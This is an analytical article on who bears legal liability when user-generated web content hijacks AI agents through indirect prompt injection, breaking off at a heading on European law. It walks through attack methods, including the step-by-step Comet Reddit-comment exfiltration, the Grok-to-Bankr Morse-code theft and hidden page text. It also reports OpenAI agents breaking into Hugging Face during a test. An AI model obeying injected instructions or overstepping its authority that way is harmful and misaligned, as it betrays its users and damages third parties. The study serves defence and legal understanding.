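# Who is liable when user-generated content hijacks an AI agent

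## How a post on a website can take control of an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions for someone, such as browsing, buying or sending messages. To work on the web, it has to read web pages, and much of the text on them comes from neither the user nor the site's operator. Visitors write forum replies, reviews and comments, and sellers write listings. Anyone who can post this user-generated content can word it so that an agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. An agent is hijacked when the injection makes it do something its user did not want.

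Somebody then loses money or suffers worse harm. The person who wrote the post is the obvious wrongdoer but may well be anonymous, so the victim will turn to the site that showed the post, the company that supplied the agent or the bank that moved the money. Whether any of them owes compensation depends on rules that mostly predate such agents and differ between the United States and the European Union.

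### How an agent works through a task

The language model inside an agent only produces text, and the software around it turns that text into clicks and payments. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to act with.

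The two parts work in a loop, which *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes for agents that operate a browser. Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Paris next weekend. The software sends the model the request and the content of the current page. The model returns one next step, such as clicking a button, and the software carries it out. The software then sends the model the updated page, and the loop repeats until the task is done. Each time, the model receives whatever is on the page, including comments and advertisements.

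The damage a wrong step can do depends on where the agent runs. An agent that runs as a browser extension can use the user's open tabs, logged-in accounts and, with the right permission, files on the computer. Other agents open a fresh browser on the user's machine, where they don't have the saved logins but can still reach the files. Remote agents run on a server, without access to the user's files or saved logins, though Shapira and colleagues point out that some of these (OpenAI's Operator was one) let the user log in during a session and keep the login for later.

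### Why the model cannot reliably tell the user from the page

The model receives the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, the web page and its own earlier output as one sequence of text. Vendors put tags around each part to mark its role. The tag around a web page means roughly "use this material, but don't follow instructions in it". But the tags are only more symbols in the same sequence, and nothing in the model's design forces it to follow them.

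In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into an ordinary field on a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the field's contents separately from the command, so that the database engine never executes those contents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the application, the model bases its prediction on that line as well as the recruiter's request. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", a deputy being a program that holds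 powers on someone else's behalf.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about what happens inside the model. The researchers trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role it was assigning to a piece of text. The training data was identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then tagged an entire short conversation about gardening as user text. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning still registered as reasoning with a probability of 85%, and as user text with a probability of only 2%. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion between roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also rewrote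 one kind of attack to keep its argument and remove its style, and its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that smarter models fall less often for blunt commands planted on a page, and that attackers have responded with methods closer to social engineering, the kind of manipulation fraudsters use on call-centre staff. Ye and colleagues accept that current models refuse many standard injections but attribute this to memorised attack patterns, which would leave the models open to new attacks. Delimiters and warnings help but "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), and OpenAI wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Both OpenAI and David C conclude that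 designers should limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. This matters for liability because a claimant may be able to point to a missing safeguard even if no complete fix exists.

### Text that people do not see

The injected text can be invisible to human visitors. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) put up a mock council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, only one of them visible. Software that extracts text from a page generally ignores styling, so it treats white text on a white background like any other text. Four of the six instructions reached the model as ordinary page text, and the extractor dropped the other two, which were in a code comment and an image description.

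Saxton controlled the whole page. Someone posting on another company's forum usually cannot restyle the page, but can use the forum's own formatting and may not need to hide anything. Shapira and colleagues used comments that read like helpful advice on the user's task or notices from the site.

A person who reads such a comment can ignore it. If a malicious page tries to fetch data from the reader's email account, the browser blocks it under the same-origin policy, a rule dating from 1995 that stops one website from reading another's data. An agent gets around the rule without breaking it, because it opens the email account just as the user would. The security firm Trail of Bits attacked several agentic browsers and found that they automatically reuse the user's logins for requests the agent makes (*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*). Darinor's *The Same-Origin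 Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026, and in four of them text on one page could get the agent to read data from another site.

### The Comet demonstration

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, two employees of the browser company Brave, published *Agentic Browser Security*, which describes an attack that began with a single Reddit comment. The attack targeted Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. It was a proof of concept, so no real victim lost anything. Brave was developing a competing agent at the time.

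1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit with instructions behind a spoiler tag, the site's own feature for masking text until a reader clicks on it.
2. A user opens the thread in Comet and clicks the button that asks for a summary of the page.
3. Comet sends part of the page to its model without separating the user's request from the page's content, and the model takes up the instructions in the comment.
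4. The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
5. It starts a new login with that address, which causes Perplexity to email a one-time code.
6. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
7. It replies to the original comment with the address and the code.

The user did nothing after clicking the summary button. The attacker reads the thread, as anyone can, and now has what they need to take over the account.

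Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it on July 27 and put in a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. On August 11 Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. A test on August 13 suggested that the flaw was fixed, and Brave published its post on August 20. Brave later added a note saying that further testing had shown Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported it again. PPC Land quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed." The two accounts conflict unless they refer to different times. Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, recorded that Brave got instructions past Comet again in October, this time using a screenshot containing text too faint for a person to notice.

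Perplexity had an earlier warning. Before launch it hired Trail of Bits to audit the browser, and in April 2025 the auditors got the agent to send a user's Gmail messages to an outside server (Trail of Bits, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, 2026). Here too the user had asked only for a summary of a page. The auditors put their text on a page they controlled, while Brave put its text in a comment on somebody else's site, but both exploited the same weakness. Perplexity's security lead credited the audit with helping to "identify and close these gaps before launch". An audit like this would be relevant to a court deciding what an agent vendor could have foreseen. By March 2026 the company was stating the general problem openly. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Perplexity adapted from its reply to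 NIST's notice, says that language models cannot reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data.

Chaikin and Sahib proposed several remedies, the first of which was to separate the user's instructions clearly from the page's content. In *Agentic Browser Security*, a comment on their post, Willison (2025) replied that nobody had convincingly managed to do this. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to two of their other proposals, which were to make the user confirm sensitive actions such as sending an email, and to keep the agent's powerful mode separate from everyday browsing. Both limit the damage even when the model treats text on the page as the user's instructions, though they make the agent somewhat less convenient to use.

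### The worked case

Mara asks a browser agent to summarise a forum thread and to order a washing machine for up to $500. One reply in the thread contains hidden text. The agent reads it, then sends $2,400 from her account, deletes a folder of family photos and posts her home address in the thread. A researcher had reported the reply to the forum six days earlier, but it was still up. Mara lives in California in one version of the case and in Spain in the other.

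The case is invented, but its parts are plausible. Li and colleagues list deleted files, unwanted transfers and leaked addresses among the harms to expect from agents. The Comet agent posted private details into a public thread, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. For all three harms to happen to Mara, her agent has to be the more powerful kind, which works inside her logged-in browser or holds credentials she gave it.

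The $500 limit shows what Mara authorised, and the researcher's report means the forum had notice. The law treats the three losses differently because they are of different kinds.

### The parties

The attacker is whoever wrote the reply, and the hosting platform is the forum that stores and shows it. Li and colleagues group site operators and people who post on sites as one class of adversary, external content providers, because anyone defending an agent has to distrust both. Their legal positions are very different, because the operator only carried text that the poster wrote.

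Mara is the user, and the agent vendor is the company that supplied her agent. The model developer is the company that made the underlying model, if that wasn't the vendor. A deployer is a business that uses an agent in its own operations or offers one to its customers, such as an appliance shop that runs a shopping agent on its website. The payment provider is the bank or payment company that carried out the transfer.

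The last party is the injured third party, who never used the agent. If Mara's sister lives at the same address, the post exposes her too, and she never agreed to any terms of service. NIST asked in its notice how developers and deployers manage the risks when agents deal with people in her position.

### Six legal terms

*Tort* is the law of civil wrongs outside contract. It lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the harm, even if the two had no earlier agreement, so it is the natural basis for a claim against a stranger or a forum. In the United States, tort is mostly state law. General tort law in the European Union remains national, so the Spanish Mara would rely largely on Spain's Civil Code.

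*Negligence* is the tort of carelessness. In American law, the claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and so caused a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Much depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. When a criminal hijacks an agent, a company that was careless can argue that the criminal alone caused the loss.

*Product liability* makes a producer liable for harm caused by a defective product. In its strict form, the claimant has to prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the producer was careless. Legislators and judges developed it with physical goods in mind, so whether a claimant can use it against an agent vendor depends first on whether software counts as a product. It also depends on what "defective" means for a system that no one knows how to make fully safe.

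*Contract* governs parties who have made an agreement. Mara accepted the vendor's terms when she installed the agent, and she has agreements with her bank and probably with the forum. Such terms can give her rights and can also limit how much she may recover, though consumer law overrides some of them. They usually do not bind her sister.

*Intermediary immunity* protects services from liability for content they carry for others. The main American rule, Section 230 (47 U.S.C. § 230), protects online services from most claims over such content. The main European rule is in the Digital Services Act (DSA). The two rules differ sharply in how much a warning like the researcher's matters.

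*Pure economic loss* is financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Many American courts refuse to award damages for it in negligence unless an exception applies. Mara's $2,400 is a clear example. The deleted photos are harder to classify, because the deletion damaged no physical object and legal systems disagree on whether data is property. The exposure of her address is not a financial loss unless she has to spend money because of it.

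## How common these attacks are and who loses from them

Whether anyone other than the attacker owes Mara compensation depends partly on what that party could have foreseen and prevented. Researchers have found little injected text on public web pages, and most of it has nothing to do with theft. Tests of how often agents follow such text are more worrying, though the results vary enormously with the model and with how hard the attacker tries.

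### Injected text on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). An automated search for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", found 27,860 matches. Tutorials on prompt injection can contain the same phrases as attacks, so two reviewers checked the matches, labelling near-identical ones in groups and reading doubtful ones individually. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in every 124,000.

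The researchers also worked out who had placed each one:

| Who placed the text | Injections | Share | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| A contributor, such as a job advertiser or marketplace seller | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| A visitor, in a comment or post | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

The reply that hijacked Mara's agent belongs in the last row, and a forum could fairly say that such replies are very rare. Visitors' injections look more common when counted by host, because operators tend to repeat one text across a whole site while visitors post in scattered places. Visitors' injections appeared on 81 of the 285 affected hosts, or 28%. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page and that a forum visitor normally cannot write.

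Most of the injected text had aims other than theft. Khodayari and colleagues sorted a slightly larger set of 15,387 injections, which included results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, by the author's apparent aim. Some injections had more than one. The largest group, 8,894, tried to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce useless output, such as the word "cabbage" five million times. About 4,100 told AI companies not to reuse personal information or copyrighted work, about 3,100 were traps to expose bots, and 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a job applicant. Only 157 tried to make the system run commands, including some to delete files, and only 13 tried to extract secrets.

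So two of Mara's three losses have counterparts in the data, though very few. The study has no category for payments, but criminals have since tried to get agents to make them. Mascellino describes one of the live sites that Zscaler found, a fake documentation page that told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. When Zscaler tested its own agent on the scam sites with 26 models, the agent made the fraudulent payment with four of them. The attackers ran these sites themselves, so no forum or marketplace was involved. They also pushed the pages up the search rankings, so counting pages can understate how often agents come across such text.

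Khodayari and colleagues present their numbers as a lower bound. Common Crawl holds little from social media feeds or from behind logins, where visitors write most. A site could also hide its injection from the archive by showing it only to AI agents. The phrase search misses other languages, text inside images, and unfamiliar wording. It would have missed the comments that Shapira and colleagues used, which read like helpful advice. The study also found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, but I would be careful with that finding because a search that starts from known phrases will mostly find known phrases. A platform that filtered for those templates might still miss a competent attacker.

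When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in the pages' HTML were gone, in some cases because a listing had expired or someone had removed the content. A victim who doesn't save a copy may therefore have trouble proving in court what the agent read. The study also cites a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, which suggests the practice is growing.

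The injections that people actually post seldom work. Khodayari and colleagues included 100 of them in pages that 13 models were asked to summarise, and the models followed them in 81 of 5,200 runs. The format of the page made a large difference. But this was a mild test, because the models had no access to accounts that an attacker could empty, and most of the people who wrote the injections weren't trying to steal anything.

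### What happens in a shop with hostile reviews

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote injections meant to do harm. Their benchmark, StakeBench, runs in a working copy of an online shop and has 264 cases. In 156 of them, the attacker injects instructions indirectly, using only product reviews, their ratings and sellers' product information, which is no more access than a real reviewer or seller has. In the other 108, included for comparison, the attacker changes the user's own instruction. The researchers tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran every case three times on each of the four combinations, for 3,168 runs in all.

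The indirect injections succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the rate by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser and by less than one point on BrowserUse. This matters when an agent vendor and a model developer blame each other, because how much a change of model raises the risk can depend on the agent.

These rates don't predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary shopping. Wang and colleagues first tried a larger pool of attacks on other models and kept those that were plausible and ran reliably, and the models they tested are now old. Some runs also failed before the agent reached the hostile text. In one set of purchase attacks, success rose from 70.8% to 97.2% when the agent started at the injection instead of at the homepage. A more competent agent could therefore be more exposed, unless it also resists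 attacks better.

Attacks on users succeeded in about half the runs, but the agent strayed far from its assigned task in fewer than one run in five. Many of these users would have received what they asked for without noticing the attack. Attacks on sellers, such as distorted reviews or malicious cancellations, succeeded more often (57% to 60%) and disrupted the user's task about twice as often.

If the hostile text had been a review that steered Mara's agent to the attacker's $480 washing machine, she would own a working machine at a price she had authorised. The loser would be a rival seller, who would never learn why the sale went elsewhere. Such attacks seem to work best when they stay close to what the user wanted. In StakeBench, attempts to induce a purchase succeeded 71% to 79% of the time when the attacker's product was the kind the user was shopping for, and about 30% of the time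 when it wasn't.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that a single hijacking typically harms the platform along with the user or seller. They reach this conclusion partly because they labelled every indirect attack on a user or seller as also harming the platform in at least one way, for instance by faking a platform notice or bypassing its authorisation rules. The overlap is plausible, since a shop whose reviews hijack customers' agents will lose trust. But the benchmark doesn't measure the platform's losses, and a platform seeking compensation would have to prove an actual loss.

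### The Grok and Bankr theft

A theft on May 4, 2026 shows who can bear the losses. It involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, and Bankr, a cryptocurrency service whose agent takes instructions through posts on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's, so anyone who controlled what Grok posted could control its wallet.

The attacker first sent the wallet a Bankr membership token, which switched on the wallet's full transfer powers. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker then posted on X, asking Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass it on to Bankr's agent. The decoded message was an order to transfer three billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB. Bankr's agent treated Grok's reply as a genuine instruction and made the transfer. The recipient soon sold the tokens.

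BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the tokens' value at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer, while the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. About 80% of the money came back, and the rest remained in dispute. Attackers who stay anonymous have much less reason to negotiate, and the DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, said this one offered to return the 80% only after people had identified him.

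Unlike in Mara's case, no user had given Grok a task. The attacker messaged Grok directly, and the closest parallel to indirect injection is the second step, where Bankr's agent acted on text from a stranger, relayed by Grok. It is also unclear who owned the money, and anyone who sued would first have to show that the loss was theirs. Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and Bankr said it did not hold the wallet's keys, although BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed and sent the transfer. The AI Incident Database lists holders of the DRB token among those harmed.

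If someone did sue Bankr for negligence, the company's history would probably be the most useful evidence. An earlier version of its agent ignored replies from Grok so that one language model couldn't pass an injection to another. Bankr dropped that safeguard when it rewrote the software, then added a stricter one after the theft. It also gave users a switch that stops replies on X from triggering any action. The danger was evidently foreseeable, since Bankr had already guarded against it once, and the precaution was easy to take.

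### How often attacks succeed on newer models

Since late 2025, security testers have competed in a recurring public contest to hijack agents through indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a round in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no trace of it.

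The contestants could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger on a forum lacks these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an attacker who keeps trying can succeed even when the rate per attempt is low. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, yet attacks on it succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

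The security company Gray Swan set up the contest with help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has continued with rounds up to August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its scenarios include leaked private data, destroyed data and unintended financial transactions, all three of which happened to Mara. A large vendor would find it hard to claim in court that it had not foreseen such harms.

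Gray Swan also turns the contestants' best attacks into a fixed benchmark. The newest results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, cover 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Against Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try and 1.0% of the time within 15 tries. The 15-try rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when the attack came directly through chat and higher ones when it arrived through tools and outside content.

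Such scores depend heavily on the attacks in the test. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 tries for Claude Opus 5, but the same model scored 4.8% on the enlarged September benchmark. In a harsher test by Google DeepMind, described in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attacker against several models in 100 scenarios. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attacks in 87 scenarios when the attacker had 150 tries, and in 66 when it had its full budget of 320. Three models with freely downloadable weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) each withstood them in only one. The researchers had switched off the safeguards that surround Gemini in Google's products, and the attacker's goals were harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse. Even so, the gap between models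 is wide enough that a vendor's choice of model could become an issue in a negligence claim.

A forum post may also reach many agents, unlike the attacks in most tests. At Fable 5.1's single-try rate of 0.1%, a post that 10,000 agents read would hijack about ten of them, assuming it worked as well as the benchmark's attacks. The attacker would not need to know who the agents' users were.

### What the defences achieve

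Anthropic's system card gives unusually direct evidence on one kind of defence, a detector that inspects incoming material before the model acts on it. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each, with and without the detectors. These are the results with the models' reasoning mode switched on:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, without detectors | With detectors | Scenarios broken at least once, without detectors | With detectors |
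|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the detectors stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but a persistent attacker still succeeded at least once in almost half of the scenarios. Sonnet 5 resisted the attacks better without detectors than Fable 5.1 did with them. A claimant might argue from this that a safer product was available. However, the attacking program had trained against earlier Claude models and may have been better suited to attacking some of the newer ones than others.

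Defences have worked less well for agents that operate a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attackers given 200 attempts broke the older Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Fable 5.1 was also most vulnerable in screen-based tasks. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 tries succeeded 4.1% of the time in those tasks and 0.3% of the time in coding.

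Asking users to confirm each sensitive action, as Chaikin and Sahib proposed, does not always protect them either. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Zenity Labs took over five AI browsers, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. A single email made Claude in Chrome share the victim's entire Google Drive with the attacker, even in the mode where the assistant asks before acting. OpenAI's browser, Atlas, followed a link under a popular social media post to a page that took control of it and made it send phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account. In another demonstration, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from placing an Amazon order to be shipped to the attacker's address. Atlas then asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order on the victim's credit card.

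### Whether anyone can fix the flaw completely

Newer evidence mostly supports the doubts of OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection can be completely fixed. Kurakin and colleagues write that it is "quite far from solved" and advise against relying on better-trained models alone. After Anthropic cut the success rate of attacks against its browser extension to 1%, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described the remaining 1% as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

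The best counterevidence is The Decoder's report that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards in place. That is real progress, but it shows only that those attacks failed, and attackers can try others. When Perplexity blocked its browser from reading local files, Zenity got around the block twice. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, told Notebookcheck, "This is not a bug we can patch away." After Zenity reported its findings, some of the five vendors issued patches, while others declined and called the behaviour intended.

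That last answer could be awkward in court, because a vendor that has received a working attack and decided not to change the behaviour can't say it was unaware. Khodayari and colleagues place "ultimate responsibility" with agent developers, since they choose the model, the form in which it receives web pages and the tools it can use. This is engineering advice and doesn't settle legal liability, but it does identify who could most easily have prevented a loss like Mara's. If the vendor had enforced the $500 limit she set in ordinary software outside the model, the $2,400 transfer would have failed no matter what the agent had read.

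## Liability of the person who posts the text

The attacker is the obvious defendant because only they meant to cause Mara's loss, although the vendor may have been best placed to prevent it. But the attacker never touched Mara's computer, so lawyers disagree about which offences the post amounts to. Even a clear offence would help her little if nobody can find the attacker or collect money from them.

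### Whether the attacker "accessed" anything

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the main US federal law against hacking, and it covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Three of its offences could fit a hijacking:

- § 1030(a)(2)(C): intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and so obtaining information.
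- § 1030(a)(4): knowingly gaining the same kind of access with intent to defraud, and so furthering the fraud and obtaining something of value.
- § 1030(a)(5)(A): knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation.

Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, argues that indirect prompt injection falls outside all three. Khanna relies on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant took money to run a licence-plate search. Department policy forbade this, but his login to the database was valid, and the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. A person either may or may not enter a system, or an area within it, and a bad purpose does not make permitted entry unauthorised. On Khanna's reading, the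 attacker never goes through a gate, because they only post text where anyone may post, and the agent then opens only accounts that its user has allowed it to open.

Unlike the sergeant, Mara's attacker has no credentials for any part of her accounts, so lack of authorisation is easy to show if a court finds that the attacker entered them at all. Access is harder to show. Kerr (2003) wrote in *Cybercrime's Scope* that no one knows what it means to access a computer, and the point is still unsettled. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* describes an August 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. In Wu's account, the court held that access means gaining entry, and that a user of Perplexity's shopping agent, not Perplexity, gained entry to Amazon. An attacker could likewise argue that only Mara entered her accounts. However, Mara's agent, unlike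 the Perplexity user's, was not doing what its user had asked.

The best argument against Khanna is the comparison with SQL injection, where the attacker also has no password and relies on the victim's own software to carry out the command. Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, treats this as unauthorised access because it uses a command contrary to its intended function, like entering a shop through the chimney. The intended-function test comes from *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose worm spread through a flaw in email software. Kerr also cites burglary and trespass cases in which courts treated entry gained by trickery as unauthorised. Khanna knows Kerr's view but uses the comparison mainly to argue that developers must defend against injection, as the Federal Trade Commission has required for SQL injection.

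Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, extends the comparison to prompt injection, though mostly to users who talk a chatbot into producing forbidden content. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) objects that such users do not bypass a password or code barrier. This answers Kilovaty well because those users are allowed to talk to the chatbot, but it would be a weak defence for someone who used a chatbot to reach a stranger's bank account.

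Federal prosecutors can also answer Khanna with 18 U.S.C. § 2(b). Under that section, a person who wilfully causes an act is guilty as if they had performed it, provided the act would have been a crime if they had done it themselves. The poster would plainly have committed a crime by opening Mara's account directly, so the SQL reading is stronger in a prosecution under (a)(2) or (a)(4). Khanna's doubts carry more weight in a civil suit, because § 2(b) is a rule of criminal law.

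### Damage caused by a sentence

Access is not an element of (a)(5)(A), so Khanna instead questions whether ordinary language counts as a program, information, code or command, and whether the attacker caused the transmission, given that the agent's own decisions came in between. The word "information" seems to settle the first question, since a forum reply is information. On the second, the offence requires a transmission that results in damage, but the attacker does not have to send anything directly to the damaged computer. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) had already suggested that inputs designed to fool a self-driving car could count as transmitted code that causes damage.

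Khanna's argument is therefore weakest here, but the offence is narrow because the CFAA defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Deleting the photos meets that definition, but sending the money probably doesn't. Kerr notes that trial courts have split on whether merely copying data counts as damage.

### Intent and Ohm's testimony

The attacker has the intent the CFAA requires, which answers Khanna's further objection that an agent cannot have it. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Someone who hides an order to send money from a stranger's account knows those facts.

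Intent is much harder to prove when no human wanted the attack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified about this to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. The main example was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" would make reports of the incident read like an indictment containing a confession. But nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do it. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm saw a place for criminal law but warned that the intent requirement, which was written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws in some cases.

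Ohm's remedies targeted companies. Ohm proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Ohm also urged strict liability where agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

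The gap Ohm described is no defence for Mara's attacker, but it could help someone whose post did more than they intended. Suppose a prankster wants agents to write nonsense, but one agent deletes a folder instead. Subsection (a)(5)(A) requires intent to cause damage, which the prankster may not have had. Recklessness is enough under (a)(5)(B), but only if the person intentionally accessed the computer, so liability would again depend on the dispute about access.

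*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that directs the Attorney General to give priority to CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. The order cannot widen the offences. Senator Josh Hawley has also proposed a bill that, according to Roll Call, would confirm that hacking penalties apply to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Mara's attacker took over her agent rather than deploying one, so whether the bill would apply would depend on its wording.

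### Why Mara would probably not sue under the CFAA

Victims can sue under § 1030(g), but only for certain kinds of harm. The only one that fits Mara is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. "Loss" mainly means the cost of responding to the attack and restoring data, plus the consequences of an interruption of service. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court said this definition focuses on technological harms, so a judge may refuse to count the stolen $2,400. The bill for recovering the photos would count, but it would have to be very large for Mara to reach the threshold. Even then, she could recover only economic damages, not the sentimental value of the photos.

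California's hacking statute, Penal Code § 502, suits her better. Its definition of access includes instructing a computer and causing output from it, which fits prompt injection fairly well. It also sets no minimum loss for a civil claim and lets the court award attorney's fees.

### Fraud, theft and conversion

To prove wire fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343), a prosecutor must show a scheme to obtain money or property through materially false statements, an intent to defraud, and the use of interstate communications, but does not have to show access to a computer. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* predicts that prosecutors will add this charge to a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The attacker might argue that the post deceived only software. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a securities case about a hacker, a federal appeals court said that misrepresenting one's identity to get into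 a computer is plainly deceptive, but doubted that exploiting a weakness in code is. Text that poses as the user's own instruction seems closer to misrepresenting identity. Victims cannot sue under the wire fraud statute, but if the attacker is convicted, the court will normally order restitution.

Mara can sue the attacker for conversion, the tort of taking or destroying someone else's property. California courts allow conversion claims for money if the claimant can identify a specific sum, which here is $2,400. The attacker also committed theft under state law, and Penal Code § 496(c) lets the victim claim three times her actual damages from someone who knowingly receives stolen property. The California Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that this can apply to money taken by fraud. The negligence rule that usually bars recovery of pure economic loss does not apply, because the attacker acted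 on purpose.

A claim over the photos is less certain. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), the Ninth Circuit applied California's law of conversion to an internet domain name, which suggests that conversion can also cover files, but Mara would still have to put a dollar value on the photos. Her address is not property, but she could sue for the public disclosure of private facts. The attacker would reply that addresses are often in public records.

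A business whose agent gave away confidential information may have a trade-secret claim, although such a claim raises novel questions, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Prompt Injection Hacking*.

### European and British computer crime law

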